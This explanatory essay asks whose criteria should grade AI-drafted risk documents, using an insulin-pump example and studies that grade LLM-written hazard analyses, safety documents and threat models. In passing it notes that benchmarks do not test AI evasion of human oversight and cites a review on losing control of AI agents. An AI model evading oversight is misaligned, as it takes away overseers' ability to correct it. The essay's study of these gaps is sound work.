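# Whose quality criteria should grade AI-generated risk assessments and threat models?

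## What is being graded, and what would make a grade valid?

A risk assessment sets out how something could go wrong, how likely that is, and how much harm would follow. Engineers write one before a product goes on sale, security teams before software goes live, and intelligence agencies when a government has to decide what to do about a rival. People in all three fields have begun using large language models to draft these assessments. Somebody then has to decide whether a draft is good enough to use.

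The usual tool for that decision is a rubric, a written list of criteria with levels or points for each, like those teachers use to grade essays. For a risk assessment, the criteria might include a stated cause for every danger or a clear statement of how confident the writer is. Whoever writes the list decides what counts as a good assessment. Practitioners, regulators, measurement specialists, users of the documents and people exposed to the risk all have a claim to write it, and they want different things from it.

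### One insulin pump, four documents

A product such as a wearable insulin pump for people with diabetes can call for four different documents about risk. The pump delivers insulin slowly day and night, gives a larger dose at meals, and exchanges data with an app on the wearer's phone over Bluetooth.

The first is a hazard analysis, a systematic search for the ways a system could cause harm. Engineers often lay it out as a table. One row might list a failure (insulin delivery stops), its cause (the battery runs flat overnight), the harm (dangerously high blood sugar), and a control (an alarm at 20% charge).

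A threat model describes how someone could deliberately cause harm by attacking a system, and what should be done about it. A threat model for the pump might include this entry: "An attacker within Bluetooth range poses as the phone and orders a large dose. To prevent this, the pump should obey only a phone that holds the key from pairing."

Before the pump goes on sale, the manufacturer may also have to make a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It starts from a broad claim and breaks it into smaller ones that tests can support. For example, the manufacturer might claim that losing the app cannot interrupt background insulin, and cite as evidence that the pump kept to its programme in 500 test disconnections. Reviewers of a safety case look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or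 an inference. One defeater here is that the testers cut the connection cleanly each time, and never had the phone repeatedly drop out and reconnect for hours.

An intelligence assessment is a judgement, usually about what other people are doing or will do, for a reader who has to act on it. Martin, a counterintelligence analyst writing under a pen name, describes intelligence in *ai and expertise* as work that decision-makers delegate to reduce their uncertainty. A health ministry worried about the pump might receive this: "We judge it unlikely that a criminal group will attack pumps of this type in the next year. Our confidence is moderate, because the judgement rests on two sources."

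### What models already write

The best-known examples from 2026 come from intelligence. On April 9 the deputy director of the CIA, Michael Ellis, said in a speech that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) dates the report to 2025, when the agency had more than 300 AI projects. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) describes it as written with no human involvement. Ellis also said that AI "coworkers" would both help analysts draft key judgments and compare drafts with the tradecraft standards, the nine standards for analytic writing in US Intelligence Community Directive 203.

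In the other example, a false intelligence report written with AI nearly led the US military to board a Chinese ship. The report circulated through the military in the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, and said the ship was in the Middle East carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. According to Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* (2026), which retells their reporting, an analyst at Special Operations Command had asked a chatbot to assess intelligence about the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and got the cargo wrong. The analyst then used AI again to write up this conclusion in the usual format of an intelligence report.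 Aircraft were already in the air when officials examined the intelligence more closely and found the mistake.

That second use of AI gave the report the form that military readers expect but did not correct the error about the cargo. A rubric confined to format and clarity would probably have passed the report. Such a document has surface completeness, meaning that every expected section and element is present, whether or not the content is right. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, warns that AI assessments sound authoritative, so analysts may give them too much weight, and that generative models produce many "convincing-but-wrong hypotheses".

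Researchers have also had models draft the engineering and security documents, and have published grades for the resulting hazard analyses, threat models and safety-case arguments.

### Grading before anyone knows the answer

In the ship case, officials could at least go back to the intelligence. Most risk judgements can't be checked this way when someone has to grade them, and the pump example shows why.

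On February 12, 2024, Tandem Diabetes Care released version 2.7 of the iPhone app for its t:slim X2 insulin pump. The app could crash repeatedly, and the phone's operating system would relaunch it each time. The repeated reconnecting produced excessive Bluetooth traffic, which could drain the pump's battery until the pump shut down and stopped delivering insulin. By April 15 there had been 224 reported injuries and no reported deaths, according to the FDA's recall notice, *Tandem Diabetes Care, Inc. Recalls Version 2.7 of the Apple iOS t:connect*. In August the company warned that batteries might still be draining in pumps whose owners had installed the first repair.

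Suppose an engineer is grading a draft hazard analysis in January 2024, a month before that release. The draft's row about the flat battery gives a cause, a harm and a control, so it earns full marks on a rubric that requires those three things. The crash loop is missing, but the engineer can't notice the gap without a list of future accidents to compare the draft with.

Waiting to see whether an attack happens does not always show whether an assessment was right. If nobody attacks the pump for a year, the countermeasure may have worked, or the threat may never have been real. An attack would not refute the judgement that one was "unlikely", since unlikely things happen. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) note in a footnote to *Data Annotation as Measurement* that if the truth were available for every item, nobody would need people to score the items.

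So graders rely on features of the text, such as whether each hazard has a cause, whether the writer cites evidence, and whether the conclusion follows from what comes before it. These features are proxies for whether the document is right about the risk and whether someone who relies on it will be safer, which is what everyone cares about. How good these proxies are is an empirical question. It includes both whether graders agree with each other and whether their grades reflect the document's accuracy and its effect on safety, and people often conflate the two.

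### Agreement between raters

A rater is a person who applies a rubric to a document. An AI model that does this is called a model grader. Inter-rater reliability is how closely independent raters agree about the same documents. It matters because a grade is of little use if it depends on who read the draft. The US Office of the Director of National Intelligence has a rubric for intelligence reports, the ODNI Rating Scale, and researchers have measured how closely raters using it agree.

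The simplest measure is the share of documents on which two raters give the same verdict, but it flatters them. Suppose two raters each pass 90 drafts out of 100 and agree on 90 of the 100. If both had handed out their passes at random they would still have agreed on about 82, because 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic for two raters, takes this into account:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

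Here that is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Among the alternatives, Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters, even when some grades are missing, and on a five-point scale it can count 1 versus 5 as a worse disagreement than 4 versus 5. The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is for continuous scores.

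The level of agreement that counts as enough is a convention. Many researchers call a kappa above 0.61 "substantial", following a scale that two statisticians drew up for behavioural science in 1977. In *Measurement Without Validity*, a critique of how researchers test AI agents, Caban (2026) sees no reason to treat that scale as authoritative for such tests. Caban proposes an alpha of at least 0.70 for scores that concern safety or risk, and at least 0.80 for scores that decide whether a system goes into use. Many studies would have trouble showing that they meet any threshold. Of the 55 papers in Caban's hand-picked sample, 26 reported no agreement statistic that corrects for chance.

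Even perfect agreement between raters is weak evidence that they are right. Suppose three engineers grade four draft hazard analyses for the insulin pump on one criterion, "covers the causes of lost insulin delivery thoroughly". If all three take "thoroughly" to mean "at length", they can agree on every grade while grading how long each draft is rather than how well it covers the causes.

| Draft | Causes listed | Mentions the app draining the battery | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 |
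|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | No | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| B | 12 | No | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| C | 5 | Yes | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| D | 4 | Yes | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The raters agree on every draft, so any of the usual agreement statistics equals 1. But if the grade was meant to identify the drafts that would have warned the company about the failure that hurt people, all twelve verdicts are wrong.

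Harvey and colleagues, who reviewed 132 publications on the labelling and scoring of data and interviewed ten people who do it, describe how raters can agree and still be wrong because they share a misreading of the concept, start from the same flawed assumption, or follow an ambiguous instruction in the same way. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, adds that oversimplified guidelines can produce high agreement by themselves. Anyone who designs a rubric for risk documents may therefore be tempted to ask "Is there a severity column?", which will get near-perfect agreement, instead of "Are the severities right?", which will not. As James points out, low agreement may reflect a question that is open to more than one reading, so it does not necessarily mean that the raters are careless.

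*Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) describes two panels of people who scored the same set of summaries. Both panels were consistent, with reliabilities of 0.79 and 0.83 for their average scores. An AI judge agreed with one panel closely enough to look strongly validated, but its scores were uncorrelated with the other panel's. The study covers a single dataset, does not identify the cause of the split, and leaves open which panel was right, if either was. The result is still a concern for grading risk documents, because the most common evidence that a model grader works is that it "agrees with our experts".

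### Validity, in four questions

Validity is how far a score measures the quality it is meant to measure. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, separate four levels between an idea and a number. For the pump, these are a loose background concept ("a good hazard analysis"), an explicit definition of it ("names every way the pump could seriously hurt its wearer, with the correct causes"), an instrument (an eight-item rubric), and a measurement (this draft scored 14 out of 16). They find that machine-learning researchers tend to go from the loose concept to the instrument without defining the concept. The three raters in the table had skipped the same step, since nobody had told them what "thoroughly" meant.

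Specialists divide validity in various ways. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, lists six aspects, following the psychometrician Samuel Messick. For graded risk documents, four questions matter most.

Content validity is the extent to which the criteria cover the quality being graded. A rubric for the pump could have thirty criteria and still omit the phone's operating system, and adding more criteria of the same sort would not help. Caban cites an analysis that mapped 194,955 questions from AI benchmarks onto the capabilities listed in a European regulatory taxonomy. Almost 62% of the relevant coverage was of the tendency to make things up, and none was of the ability to evade human oversight.

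Scores that reflect the quality being graded are usually said to have construct validity, though many writers, including Caban, use that term for validity as a whole and treat the other kinds as evidence for it. One can test whether scores reflect quality by changing a draft on purpose. The score should rise when an expert adds a hazard the draft had missed, and stay the same when someone adds a page of boilerplate. Caban reports a crude failure in one benchmark for AI agents, where agents that did nothing passed 38% of the airline booking tasks.

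Do the scores agree with an independent measure, such as whether the answer was right? This is criterion validity, and it is where the missing truth hurts most. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of evaluations that bear on whether people could lose control of AI agents, sets the question aside because no gold-standard measure exists for what those evaluations try to capture. Safety engineers and security teams are somewhat better off. They can compile a reference set, a list of hazards or threats against which to check a draft, from accident records, from faults that someone planted deliberately, or from the work of experts who have not seen the draft. Two fractions then describe the result:

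precision = correct items in the draft / all items in the draft

recall = items in the reference set that the draft found / all items in the reference set

Suppose a model's hazard analysis for the pump has 12 entries and the experts' reference set has 10 hazards. Nine of the entries are correct, so precision is 9/12, or 0.75. Those nine cover six of the reference hazards, so recall is 6/10, or 0.60. The other three correct entries are two repeats and one real hazard that the experts had not thought of. A writer can usually raise recall by listing more hazards, though this lowers precision somewhat, so either number alone is easy to game.

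The draft's best entry is a hazard that the experts missed. If a rater counts only entries in the reference set as correct, that hazard is marked as an error and precision drops to 8/12, or 0.67. An analyst who had foreseen Tandem's crash loop in January 2024 could have lost marks for it in the same way. The reference set is also not independent of the rubric when the same experts write both. The two will share those experts' blind spots, so a high correlation between them is weaker evidence than it seems.

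Consequential validity concerns how using the scores changes behaviour. Some specialists exclude it from validity because it concerns a test's effects and not its truth. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) argues that these effects are part of validity, because using a measure changes how people understand the thing it measures. The argument is persuasive for risk documents. Once graders award points for a severity column, every draft will have one, and after a few years engineers may come to think that having a severity column is what makes a document a hazard analysis.

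Grades can also decide what happens to a document and its writer. In February 2026 the CIA (2026) announced that its director, John Ratcliffe, had ordered the retraction or substantial revision of 19 intelligence products. The President's Intelligence Advisory Board had reviewed hundreds of reports from the past decade and picked out these 19 on the grounds that they fell short of the tradecraft standards and were not independent of political considerations. *Pulling Reports, Playing Politics* (Stabile, 2026) examines one of the withdrawn assessments, on the role of women in white supremacist violence, and argues that its analysis was strong. CIA analysts who have followed these events now have a reason to write with the next review board in mind, whether or not that helps the readers who have to act on their reports.

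## How have AI-drafted hazard analyses been graded?

Researchers have usually asked a language model for part of a hazard analysis and had a few engineers grade the result. In one study, between 19% and 37% of the scenarios were judged valid, and in another, 98% were judged correct and useful. Both studies included OpenAI's GPT-4o, so the gap probably comes more from differences in the tasks and graders than from progress in AI.

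### HAZOP and STPA

Most of these studies use one of two methods. HAZOP, short for hazard and operability study, began at the British chemical company ICI in the 1960s, as *Assessing Cyber Risks in Hydropower Systems Through HAZOP and Bow-Tie Analysis* (2026) recounts. A team goes through the design one part at a time. It takes a property of the process, such as flow or pressure, and combines it with a guide word such as NO, MORE, LESS, REVERSE or OTHER THAN. Each combination is a deviation, and the team asks what could cause it, what would follow, and what safeguards exist. For the flow of insulin in a wearable pump, part of the worksheet might look like this:

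| Guide word | Deviation | Cause | Consequence | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NO | No insulin flows | Blocked tube | Dangerously high blood sugar | Blockage alarm |
| MORE | Too much insulin flows | Motor keeps running after a dose | Dangerously low blood sugar | Hourly dose limit |
| OTHER THAN | The wrong liquid flows | Wearer loads insulin of another strength | Every dose is wrong | Cartridge that fits only one product |

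System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a newer method from MIT, starts from the commands that parts of a system give each other. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, describe four steps, which would go roughly as follows for the pump:

1. Name the losses to avoid, such as injury to the wearer, and the hazards that could lead to them, such as the wearer getting less insulin than they need.
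2. Draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what commands what. The wearer instructs the app, the app instructs the pump's controller, the controller drives the motor, and readings travel back the other way.
3. Look for unsafe control actions. A command to deliver insulin can be unsafe in four ways: it never comes, it comes when insulin would do harm, it comes too early, too late or out of order, or it stops too soon or goes on too long.
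4. Write loss scenarios that explain how each of these could happen. For instance, a crashing app drains the pump's battery, as in the Tandem recall, and the controller can't send the command.

The STPA handbook, which the method's inventors wrote, says accidents can come from "unsafe interactions of system components, none of which may have failed". Tandem's case fits this description, since the phone was working as designed when it relaunched the app.

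Raeisdanaei and colleagues calculate that the method can generate 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios for a small system with 5 components and 20 control actions. Because there are so many, engineers would like a model to write them, but grading them also takes a lot of work.

### One set of answers, four scores

The most quoted figure in this literature comes from Diemert and Weber's *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?* (2023), which tested the January 2023 version of ChatGPT. Diemert and Weber described three increasingly complex versions of a water heater to it and asked 78 yes-or-no questions based on STPA's guide phrases. One was whether opening the inflow valve too early could push the outgoing water above 90°C. ChatGPT correctly answered no, but wrongly added that the valve does not affect the outgoing water's temperature. It can, because incoming water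 can cool the tank.

The two authors, both experienced in STPA, marked every word of every answer as correct and useful, correct but not useful, or incorrect. Other papers often repeat that 64% of the responses were useful. This means that 50 of the 78 contained at least one passage that the authors marked correct and useful. The same marks also give three other scores:

| What is counted | Score |
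|---|---|
| Answers with at least one correct and useful passage | 64% |
| Answers with nothing marked incorrect | 41% |
| Words marked correct and useful | 35% |
| Words marked correct, whether useful or not | 72% |

An engineer looking for ideas would care about the 64%, while one who wanted to paste the answers into a safety document would care about the 41%. Later papers also differ in which number they use. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, cites the 64%, while Raeisdanaei and colleagues write that Diemert and Weber found less than half of the output correct. That claim is true only if correct text that didn't help the analyst counts as wrong.

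The marking was also somewhat generous. When one author thought a passage was useful and the other thought it was only correct, they marked it as useful. They calculated their high kappa of 0.89 after meeting to discuss their marks and changing some of them. The clearest result was the rise in the share of incorrect words, from 11% for the simplest heater to 36% for the most complex, which was still far simpler than most real systems.

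Diemert and Weber also noticed that reading ChatGPT's reasons, even wrong ones, prompted them to think of things that were not in the answer, so an incorrect entry can still be useful to an analyst.

Charalampidou, Zeleskidis and Dokas tested the later GPT-4 on STPA in 2024. According to Siddique, an expert needed to correct about half of the unsafe control actions it wrote. "Needs no correction" is a stricter criterion than "contains something useful", because an otherwise helpful entry fails it if one clause is false. Meeting the stricter criterion half the time could therefore be a better performance than meeting the looser one 64% of the time.

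In 2025 Raeisdanaei and colleagues reused Diemert and Weber's three labels and reported much higher scores for GPT-4o. They gave it a control diagram of an aircraft's wheel brakes from the STPA handbook and asked for 50 unsafe control actions and 50 loss scenarios. Annotators familiar with STPA labelled 39 of the control actions (78%) and 49 of the scenarios (98%) correct and useful.

One of those scenarios was a communication error that stops a satellite from collecting scientific data. The researchers had left hazards from the handbook's other examples in the prompt, and 22 of the 50 scenarios concerned these hazards. The annotators passed all 22, although the paper defines an incorrect scenario as one that does not pertain to the system or its environment. The researchers reply that STPA allows a scenario to link to a hazard without any unsafe control action. That is true, but a satellite's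 data collection still has nothing to do with wheel brakes. If those 22 had been marked incorrect, the score would have been 27 out of 50, or 54%. Because the annotators marked only the 50 scenarios that GPT-4o wrote, even a perfect score would not show that it had found all the important ones.

### Comparing a draft with an expert's version

A grader can also compare the draft with one that experts have written. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, gave GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama and Gemini the same piping and instrumentation diagram, the standard drawing of a plant's pipes, valves and sensors. Each model produced HAZOP worksheets dozens of pages long without human help. All four scored above 86% for similarity to an expert's worksheet, but only 19% to 37% of their scenarios were "semantically valid".

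HAZOP worksheets use such a small and repetitive vocabulary that a wrong one can look very much like a right one. "Valve A sticks shut and pressure rises in the reactor" becomes nonsense if "A" is changed to "B" and valve B is on a pipe that isn't connected to the reactor, but a measure of textual similarity would rate the two sentences as nearly identical. Writing more scenarios did not help much. Gemini wrote the most, about 34 per worksheet, but even at the best validity rate in the study, only about 13 of those would be valid. The models' safeguards were also mostly procedures, which protect people only if somebody follows them.

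The largest and newest of these comparisons comes from the car industry. Under the standard ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazardous event for severity, exposure (how often the situation arises) and controllability (how easily a driver or someone else could avoid the harm). A lookup table converts the three ratings into a risk class from A to D, where D requires the most safety work, or into "QM", which means ordinary quality management is enough. For *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) assembled 3,000 such analyses from industrial projects and tested nine models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on 1,000 of them.

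A model grader compared the written parts of each draft with the experts' text. Its scores correlated closely with those of certified engineers on a sample of 180 outputs. When the prompt included three worked examples, every model scored above 0.95 out of 1 for naming the people at risk, but none scored above 0.2 for hazard logic, the chain of events that leads from the malfunction to the accident in the given situation.

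The risk classes were poor as well. GPT-5.5 had the best macro-F1, at 0.261. Macro-F1 averages F1, which combines precision and recall, over the classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. A few simple rules that the researchers wrote for comparison, such as "a pedestrian means the highest severity", scored 0.171 and beat 5 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. These models are much newer than the ones in the HAZOP study, so the weakness persisted after GPT-4o. However, all 3,000 cases concern the same malfunction, a car that produces drive force when it shouldn't, and the prompt names it, so the models never had to discover it.

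Some of the low score for hazard logic may be due to the expert answers used for grading. In one case that Wu and colleagues present as a typical error, the expert's text has the car going downhill towards another vehicle 33 metres ahead. The model's text describes a straight road and leaves out the distance. The scenario included the distance, so omitting it was a fair reason to lose marks, but the scenario as printed in the paper doesn't mention a hill. If other cases are like this, the models are losing marks for leaving out details that the experts added to the scenario.

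The same experiment shows that grading by accuracy alone can favor a more dangerous prompt. When the researchers told the models to write out their reasoning before answering, at least six of the nine assigned the right risk class more often. But across all nine, the share of risky cases (classes A to C) that the models dismissed as QM rose from 14.9% to 41.0%. QM is a common answer in the data, so a model that gives it more often can gain accuracy while missing more risky cases.

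### Following the method

Specialists in a method often grade whether a draft follows it. *Using ChatGPT for STPA* (2024), presented at an MIT workshop, shows a chat in which ChatGPT was given the STPA handbook and asked to name hazards for a telecommunications satellite. None of its hazards complied with the handbook. For example, it listed a thermal control malfunction that overheats the equipment. In STPA, that is a possible cause of a hazard, while the hazard itself must be an unsafe state of the whole system. A satellite engineer would still want to know about the overheating.

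Experts in human reliability analysis, which examines how operators might make mistakes in an emergency, also gave a mixed verdict. Hildebrandt and Arigi (2025), in *From Checklists to Chatbots*, had Claude Opus 4.1 invent two accidents at a nuclear plant, each involving a burst tube in a steam generator, and analyse them with a method from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Two experts in that method reviewed the analysis. They wrote that the human failures it listed were "not incorrect" but at the wrong level of detail. For example, Claude had treated cooling the reactor and lowering its pressure as separate tasks, while analysts usually combine them because each affects the other. It had also skipped the required task analysis and mixed in terms from other methods. Hildebrandt and Arigi concluded that the model knew a good deal about nuclear plants but its analysis was unsuitable for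 a regulator.

Some of this may be pedantry, but in human reliability analysis each step supplies the input for the next. Claude named the "dominant failure modes" before anyone had calculated a probability, so it had no basis for calling them dominant. Kaya, Bovell and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, found similar lapses with other models and methods. ChatGPT and Gemini, working alone on STPA and another systems method, failed to follow up on their own earlier outputs.

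Software can enforce some of the method. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (July 2026), Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues present an STPA tool they built. For every command in the system, the tool creates an empty slot for each of the four kinds of unsafe control action. The model has to fill each slot or explain why that kind doesn't apply. Automatic checks then look for faults such as vague wording, missing confidence levels and unverified safety standards. The tool won't produce a PDF until the draft passes or an engineer gives a written reason for overriding the checks.

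The tool puts something in every slot, so its output can look complete when the analysis is not. When eight of DeepSeek V3's answers were cut off midway, the software logged the problem and entered "not applicable" in those slots. Filling every slot may not be desirable. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026), which applies a similar set of guide words to a breast-screening robot, reports that "early" and "late" did not give distinct hazards for steps that are purely logical decisions.

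Tetteh and colleagues ran five models on an emergency brake, an infusion pump and a drone's landing system. GPT-4o wrote an average of 45 unsafe control actions per system and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 183. The researchers call this a difference in thoroughness, but nobody has checked whether the extra 138 describe real dangers. Another test gives some reason for suspicion. The researchers had the tool analyse itself and used a keyword scanner to count how many of eight governance themes appeared in the result. The scanner found three themes when the tool worked from a 227-word description of itself, and all eight when it worked from a 490-word description with the same components. Tetteh and colleagues acknowledge that the scanner partly measures volume, and that no practising safety engineer has scored the tool's analyses.

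### A first draft that saves time

Engineers at Idaho National Laboratory, a US government nuclear research site, used a more practical criterion. In *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis*, Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues (2026) had a Microsoft drafting tool running GPT-4o write one chapter of a safety document for a facility that will test small reactors. The chapter describes the plant and summarizes its safety case. It is not a hazard analysis, though the tool drew on hazard evaluations to write it. Nuclear safety analysts reviewed the chapter, and the team called it "an acceptable technical first draft" that should save about half the work of writing one by hand.

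The analysts' comments make the draft sound worse than that. It described safety systems from other kinds of reactor and gave a power of 600 megawatts, although the facility can host reactors of only up to 20 megawatts. It left out facility-specific information that the analysts considered critical, and it contained leftover instructions and remarks that the AI agents had made to each other.

The project team also compared three models on a single section of the chapter, scoring each from 1 to 5 on four criteria, with 3 as the minimum acceptable level:

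| Criterion | Microsoft tool (GPT-4o) | ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual correctness | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Technical semantics | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Completeness | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Traceability and citation | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Average | 2.5 | 3.3 | 5 |

The Microsoft tool's section gave the limit on leaks from the containment building as 10,500 cubic centimetres per second, but the limit in the design document is 5,500. A grader would have to fail the section if the test was whether it was correct or needed no correction, but could pass it if the test was whether it was a useful place to start or, apparently, whether the tool saved time.

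The time saving is the least well supported of these verdicts. The analysts estimated it after reading the chapter, and the report does not describe anyone timing the work with and without the tool, yet it later calls the saving "demonstrated" and "validated". How much time a draft saves depends on how long it takes to find the errors, and a wrong but plausible leak limit could take a while to spot. Clegg, Habli and McDermid, in *Using GPT-4 to Generate Failure Logic*, ask whether "fast but flawed" analysis could still be useful. It may well be if an expert checks the draft line by line, but saving time by checking less would not be worthwhile.

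The newer models' scores are encouraging, but they come from one section and one set of source documents. The scores also depend heavily on what each criterion covers. For example, GPT-5.2 got full marks for factual correctness although its section did not mention the reactor protection system.

### How far to trust the experts

Nearly all of these grades rest on expert judgement, and risk analysts do not agree very well. In ASSURANCE, a European benchmark exercise reported by Lauridsen and colleagues in 2002, seven teams separately analysed the risks of the same ammonia storage plant. Their frequency estimates for the same accident sometimes differed by orders of magnitude. If one team's report had been used as the answer key for the others, some professional analyses would have failed.

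The engineers who reviewed the SAFARI cases did much better, agreeing on about 90% of the labels before a senior colleague settled the rest. But they were reviewing analyses that other engineers had already written, whereas the ASSURANCE teams started from the plant. Agreeing that an existing rating looks reasonable is much easier than arriving at the same rating independently. Wu and colleagues also report the 90% without correcting for chance agreement.

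Published answer keys have gaps too. When Raeisdanaei and colleagues had GPT-4o match hazards to losses in the STPA handbook's examples, its precision was only 50% on the radiation therapy machine example. But some of the links counted as errors were ones the handbook should have included, such as the link between the hazard of exposing a bystander to radiation and the loss "physical injury to a patient or nonpatient".

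Siddique argues that such disagreement is partly legitimate. An unexpected robot arm movement might be a minor hazard in a supervised factory cell and a critical one in the home of someone with dementia, so no severity rating is right everywhere. Five experienced engineers would also draw five different diagrams of how the same system could fail. This is a good argument against treating one expert's analysis as the only right answer, but the satellite in the wheel brakes and the doubled leak limit are wrong by any standard. A grader could reasonably fail a draft for such errors and still accept a range of severity ratings, as long as the draft includes reasons for its rating.

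Siddique also worries that graders who start from the model's list of hazards tend to check its entries and spend less effort looking for what is missing. Siddique estimates that 60% to 70% of their effort goes to checking, based on research into automation in general, but no one has measured this for hazard analysis. One remedy is for graders to write their own list of hazards before they open the draft. That would take up much of the time the model was meant to save, so it is probably worth doing only for a sample of drafts and for any system whose failure could kill someone.

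## Can AI-drafted threat models be checked against an answer key?

An answer key can show that an AI-drafted threat model missed a known threat, but it is much worse at showing that an entry in the draft is wrong, because nobody has a complete list of the ways to attack a system. *ThreMoLIA* (2025), the plan for an AI threat-modelling tool, notes that the field has no agreed benchmark for judging a threat model. Researchers have made do with human-written lists of threats, weaknesses deliberately built into a system, and AI models that judge how closely a draft resembles a reference text.

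### STRIDE on a diagram of the pump

Most of these studies use STRIDE, a method from Microsoft named after the initials of six kinds of threat. The analyst first draws a data-flow diagram, which shows where information enters a system, where it goes and where it stays. A very simple one for the insulin pump has four elements and three arrows:

wearer → phone app → pump controller → dose log

The wearer is an external entity, meaning a person or system outside the system being analyzed. The app and the controller are processes, the log is a data store, and the arrows are data flows. *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen) sets out which threats the method considers for each type of element. The pump examples are illustrations.

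| Threat | Example for the pump | Elements to check |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | An attacker's phone poses as the wearer's | External entities, processes |
| Tampering | Someone alters a dose command on its way to the pump | Processes, data flows, data stores |
| Repudiation | The wearer denies ordering a dose, and no record settles it | External entities, processes |
| Information disclosure | A stranger picks up the wearer's doses over Bluetooth | Processes, data flows, data stores |
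| Denial of service | Constant connection requests keep the real app from getting through | Processes, data flows, data stores |
| Elevation of privilege | An app that may only read doses finds a way to order them | Processes |

That makes 2 combinations for the wearer, 12 for the two processes, 3 for the log and 9 for the arrows, or 26 in all. The analyst uses published checklists to work out how each one could happen in this system, and drops any that the design rules out.

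### How people score

Scandariato and colleagues also measured how well people do this. Over three years, they had 57 master's students in computer science work in teams on an online newspaper system. Two of the researchers decided which threats in Microsoft's checklists applied to the system, then marked the students' reports separately. In the first two years, the two markers disagreed on fewer than 4% of 260 threats.

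On average, the ten teams from those two years listed 21 correct threats and 5 incorrect ones, and missed 39. Their average precision was 0.81 and recall 0.36. In the third year, when the system had login and access controls, four more teams did slightly worse, with precision of 0.76 and recall of 0.31. The students rated the method as fairly easy and did not seem to realise how much they had missed.

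Individual teams varied widely around the averages. One team found 53 of its 55 threats and another found 8 of 60, though they had chosen different parts of the system to analyse. The team that found 53 also listed the most incorrect threats, 15. The participants were students, so the figures are a baseline for trained beginners, not professionals.

The results also depend on how the researchers built the key. A threat, even a real one, counted as correct only if it matched an entry in the checklists. The teams listed each threat once, letting one eavesdropping threat stand for every data flow, and the researchers scored them on that basis, which was fair. If the researchers had required every threat at every element, the key would have held 214 threats on average, and 21 correct threats would have covered about a tenth of it.

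### Threats that people listed

*A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues, 2025) compared AI drafts with people's work on a larger scale. It scored 56 threat models from six AI tools, covering two applications that use biometric authentication, against four baselines representing the work of novices and experts. The AI-generated threats somewhat resembled the human ones, but the scores were low, and the tools did particularly badly at finding expert-level threats. How a tool prompted its model mattered about as much as the model's ability to reason.

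Several baselines are better than a single key because they can show whether a tool matches beginners or experts. The matching is less convincing. To make it repeatable, the researchers used sentence transformers, models that convert text into numbers so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. A threat that names the right attack on the wrong component could still look like a match, just as a HAZOP entry about the wrong valve can look correct.

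The labels in the key matter too. Munshi, Pathak and colleagues (2025), in *ACSE-Eval*, assembled 100 designs for systems on Amazon's cloud, and pairs of security engineers wrote the reference threat models. They classified the threats under three schemes: STRIDE, the OWASP Top 10 (a list of common risks to web applications) and MITRE ATT&CK (a catalogue of techniques that attackers use). Recall fell steeply from the first scheme to the last. These are the scores when the prompt contained the system's code and three worked examples:

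| Model | STRIDE | OWASP Top 10 | ATT&CK |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 96.8% | 85.9% | 49.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.6% | 83.5% | 46.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 87.8% | 74.6% | 40.6% |
| GPT-4o | 78.8% | 56.3% | 27.4% |

The most likely explanation is that STRIDE has only six labels, so a draft that mentions all six will rarely miss one, while ATT&CK has hundreds. Newer models would probably score higher in every column. But this study can be cited correctly both for the claim that GPT-4.1 finds 97% of threats and for the claim that it finds half.

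Some answer keys are so short that a single threat changes the result. *Threat Modeling with LLMs*, a blog post about unpublished research at Carnegie Mellon University, describes a tool that interviews a developer about a system before it looks for threats. On one sample application, the tool had a precision of 0.46 and a recall of 0.86, compared with 0.14 and 0.43 for STRIDE-GPT, an open-source tool. All the post's recall figures for general threats are multiples of one-seventh, so the key may have contained only seven of them. In that case, finding one more would raise recall by 14 percentage points. The post calls the sample too small to mean anything. It adds that precision and recall measure coverage, but what matters is how much faster a developer can produce a comparable threat model.

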